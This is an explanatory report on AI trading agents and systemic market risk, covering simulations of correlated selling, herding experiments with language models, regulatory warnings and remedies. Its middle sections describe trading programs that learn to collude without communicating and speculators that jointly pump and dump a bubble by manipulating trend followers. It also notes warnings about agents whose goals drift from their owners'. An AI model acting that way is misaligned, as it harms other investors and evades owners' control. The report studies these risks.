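In the second row, the ban raises the price by 3.7 when errors are uncorrelated but by only 0.7 when the correlation is 0.7, because a group of similar agents includes fewer extreme optimists. The shared error is still the larger problem. In the third row, any one agent can afford the whole supply and is willing to hold it, so the price equals the highest valuation in the market and disagreement does more damage than the shared error.

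The calculation covers a single moment, so it leaves out the resale option, which could raise the price further when agents disagree and short selling is banned. It also assumes that only AI agents trade. If they hold a small part of the market's money, people who don't share their error can sell to them until the price is roughly right.

### What makes AI agents sell at the same time?

Prices can also fall because many agents sell together, even if their valuations were accurate. Kohli (2026) simulated this in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* for AI agents that manage people's savings. The agents hold cash and shares in 20 large American companies, and Kohli drew the companies' underlying returns from real data for 1990 to 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

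Each agent's opinion about which stocks will do best combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to the company that supplies its model, and a part that comes from its client's circumstances. Kohli set the suppliers' market shares to match chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of it. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, these agents count as only about two independent investors, however many clients they have. With an unlimited number of equally popular suppliers, the figure would rise only to 3.5.

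The agents also follow automatic risk rules. Half of them sell shares when prices have been moving more than usual, and 30% cut a client's shareholdings in half after a 15% loss. An order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month.

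Making the agents' opinions more alike did not make the falls larger. If Ana's and Ben's agents both come to prefer one bank to another, they sell the second bank's shares and crowd into the first's, but the market as a whole hardly moves. If both follow a rule to reduce risk, they sell shares in both banks, and the selling spreads across the market.

Among agents with strong opinions, the worst falls were at least 2.1% when the opinions were independent and at least 1.4% when everyone used one supplier. This odd result depends on the square-root rule, under which further selling has less effect on a share that the agents have already pushed far from its usual price. When Kohli made price changes proportional to the size of orders, the advantage of one supplier was too small to distinguish from zero.

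Shared models did matter when Kohli gave them a mistaken view of the whole market. Agents in this test read the news too pessimistically for five days.

| Which agents made the mistake | Largest resulting fall in the market |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1.2% |
| The 80% using the largest supplier | 1.1% |
| 40%, the largest supplier's share among businesses | 0.7% |
| One in ten, with ten equal suppliers | 0.2% |

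So Kohli's main finding applies to ordinary disagreements about which companies are best. It doesn't mean that agents can safely make the same error about stocks in general. The 100 agents in the calculation above valued a single asset and had nothing else to buy when they sold it.

### Staggering the rules

Kohli then tested several ways to reduce the market-wide falls.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
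|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers of models | No detectable effect |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spread each order over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit the agents' trading on days when it is unusually heavy | 35% smaller |
| Give agents different settings for their risk rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The combined measures had no detectable cost for clients. The trading limit was almost unnecessary when the other two measures were in place, taking effect on fewer than 1% of days, compared with 15% when used alone.

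The best measure depends on what the rule reacts to. Rules that react to volatility respond to the same market data at the same moment, so varying their settings helps more (a 65% reduction) than spreading orders out (19%). Rules that react to a client's losses already trigger at different times for different clients, but each trigger causes a large sale. Spreading those sales over five days reduced the worst falls by 34%, while varying the settings had no detectable effect.

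When Kohli changed the assumptions one at a time, the 63% reduction stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternatives, including different rules for how orders move prices. However, all of these runs used the same basic model. Its agents follow formulas instead of running on language models, and they can't sell short. The model also leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales and might either buy at the lower prices or sell first. Nobody has enough data on real AI agents' orders to check the results, and Kohli had to assume what share of the market the agents manage.

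Kohli also added the agents to real price histories and found that they did the most harm in sudden crashes. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by another 8.6 percentage points. The three measures together reduced this to 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. In 2008 the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final low slightly shallower.

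Shared information matters more in other models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), 500 institutions trade with 1,000 noise traders. The institutions that use AI receive correlated signals, while those run by people receive independent ones. Orders also move prices further when the market has recently been volatile. A shared signal is more dangerous in such a market if traders can't move their money to another asset. This may be why Ross and colleagues, who simulated a market with one asset, worried more about similar AI models than Kohli does.

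### Do AI agents copy each other?

Traders may also act alike because they copy one another. Suppose an asset will pay 100 or nothing with equal probability, and each trader gets a private report that is right 70% of the time. Ana and Ben both get favourable reports and buy at a fixed price of 50. A third trader gets an unfavourable report, but Ana's and Ben's purchases reveal two favourable ones, so the third trader puts the chance of a payout at 70% and buys too. The fourth trader learns nothing from the third's purchase and faces the same choice. Economists call this an information cascade. Everyone now buys whatever their report says, so later purchases add no information about the asset.

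A price that responds to trades can prevent this. After Ana's and Ben's purchases, the price should be about 84, and the third trader, who values the asset at 70, will sell. Even professional traders don't always behave this way.

Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with language models a herding experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own reports 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's.

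When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximize profit, the models began to join some cascades. They still passed up most of the profitable cascades, and they joined more of the unprofitable ones. Owners who want higher returns would probably give their agents similar instructions, so results obtained without those instructions may overstate how independent commercial agents are.

Traders can also act independently of each other without forming independent opinions. Two copies of a model can ignore each other and still sell at the same moment because they read the same announcement in the same way. In a presentation, Lee (2026) listed three reasons that earlier researchers had given for expecting AI trading to be more correlated: collusion, a small number of suppliers, and reliance on the same models. Trusting its own private report doesn't protect an agent against any of these. If all the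 agents get their private reports from the same model, following those reports makes them more alike.

### Speculators who create a bubble together

AI speculators can also learn to collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that informed trading programs could keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe two ways this happens. Some programs learn to watch the price for signs that a rival has stopped colluding, which Goldstein labels "artificial intelligence". In markets with a lot of noise, programs collude through "artificial stupidity" because they discard too many strategies while learning. Both kinds of collusion make trading harder and prices less informative.

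In later work, Goldstein and his colleagues gave the speculators the ability to plan. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market where a few informed speculators trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct the price. The speculators may push the price up together and then sell together.

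Suppose two speculators both know that an asset is worth 60. They buy 10 shares each at an average of 62, which pushes the price from 60 to 64. Trend followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price to 72. The speculators then sell at an average of 70 and make 160 between them. The trend followers sell too as the price falls, which turns the fall into a crash. Either speculator could do better by selling just before the other, so the scheme works only if both learn to wait.

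This bubble doesn't require different priors, because the speculators agree about what the asset is worth and the trend followers don't need an opinion on it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the speculators as manipulating the trend followers.

The speculators in this work learn by trial and error in a simulated market, so the results don't show that language models would do the same. But language models could lose money to such speculators. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, language models predicted that price rises would continue, and Kohli cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which they extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as people did. A market could therefore contain one group of AI traders that make the same mistake and another group that profits from it.

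### What officials have warned about

Officials at the Bank of England have mostly warned about traders that behave alike. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave an early explanation of why AI traders might become more similar. He argued that investors move their money to whichever traders perform best. Once the industry agrees on the best way to build a trading model, nobody has much reason to pay for a different one. Human traders see only part of the available information and interpret it in their own ways, which keeps the market varied. Hall called his argument an intuition and accepted that AI traders might turn out to be just as diverse.

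Hall also worried that traders would borrow more as a popular strategy's returns shrank, as the quantitative funds did before August 2007.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though it was watching for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

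By June, in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) was treating AI trading as a reason to prepare. She noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their goals have drifted from those their owners gave them. She also doubted people could realistically approve everything an agent does.

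Hall's warning had grown stronger by November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

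Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's committee still sees only limited use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system. In a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general, so the figures are weak evidence about trading in particular.

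These warnings rest mainly on reasoning and on past crises, since no AI agents have yet caused a crash that the Bank could study. For better evidence, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. Breeden hopes to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) likewise found no studies of how large numbers of agents together affect a market, and called for simulations before firms deploy the agents.

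### Which remedy fits which problem?

A remedy for shared mistakes may do nothing about disagreement, and some remedies for one can make the other worse.

| Remedy | Where it should help most | Where it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Sudden falls when buyers need time to arrive | Lasting errors about value |
| Staggered risk rules | Many agents selling at once | Bubbles among willing buyers |
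| Varied models | Errors specific to one model | Errors common to all models |
| Margin limits | Optimists buying with borrowed money, and forced sales | Agents that don't borrow |
| Easier short selling | Overpricing that pessimists recognize | Overpricing that nobody recognizes |

**Circuit breakers** temporarily stop trading after a large fall. The five-second pause in May 2010 seems to have given buyers time to return. A pause would help less if all the agents misread the news in the same way, unless it brought in people or different models. Breeden also raises the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Switching off only the AI agents would be risky if they included most of the willing buyers, since the withdrawal of many trading systems at once contributed to the 2010 crash.

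Staggered rules act before the price has fallen far. They cost little in Kohli's simulation, but firms may not adopt them without pressure. Each rule protects the client who has it, and no firm can see how many other firms' agents will sell at the same moment. An agent's owner may also dislike having their order go last in a falling market.

Using different models reduces the shared error in the first table and limits the damage from one supplier's fault. It also widens the gaps between agents' valuations, which encourages betting and, when short selling is difficult, raises prices. A regulator who required firms to use different models without making short selling easier could therefore reduce one cause of overpricing and strengthen another. Calming instructions like those Ouyang and Sui propose carry a similar risk, since giving every agent the same instruction makes them more alike.

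Margin limits set the minimum share of a purchase that traders must fund with their own money. If the minimum is 20%, a trader with 100 can buy assets worth 500. A 10% fall leaves the trader with 50 of their own money, which supports only 250 of assets, so they must sell 200. If the minimum is 50%, the same trader can buy only 200 of assets and must sell just 20 after a 10% fall. The higher minimum also leaves optimists with less money to bid up prices. It has to be in place before a crisis, because raising it during one forces people to sell, as in Geanakoplos's example. The same danger exists outside AI trading. The Bank's November report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to make similar trades in government bonds, and suggests that their sales contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs.

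Easier short selling has the best experimental support as a remedy for bubbles, since it reduced overpricing in Weitzel and colleagues' markets. It would also help arbitrageurs bet against the speculators in Dou and Goldstein's model, if a lack of shares to borrow is what holds the arbitrageurs back. But it can't correct a mistake that every trader shares, because nobody wants to sell short. Some markets let pessimists bet without risking a short seller's unlimited losses. In Galanis's experiment, they could buy "no" shares and lose at most what they paid.

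Regulators also need to know which problem they have. Kohli tested possible warning signs in 240 simulated economies, using the first half of each to predict the worst agent-driven falls in the second. The concentration of AI model suppliers did not predict these falls. An index that combined fluctuations in the agents' total orders, the market's volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56% of the variation in them. It needs only the sum of the agents' orders, which firms could report jointly without revealing any client's trades. The index measures the danger of a market-wide sale, so it could be low while a few companies' shares were in a bubble.
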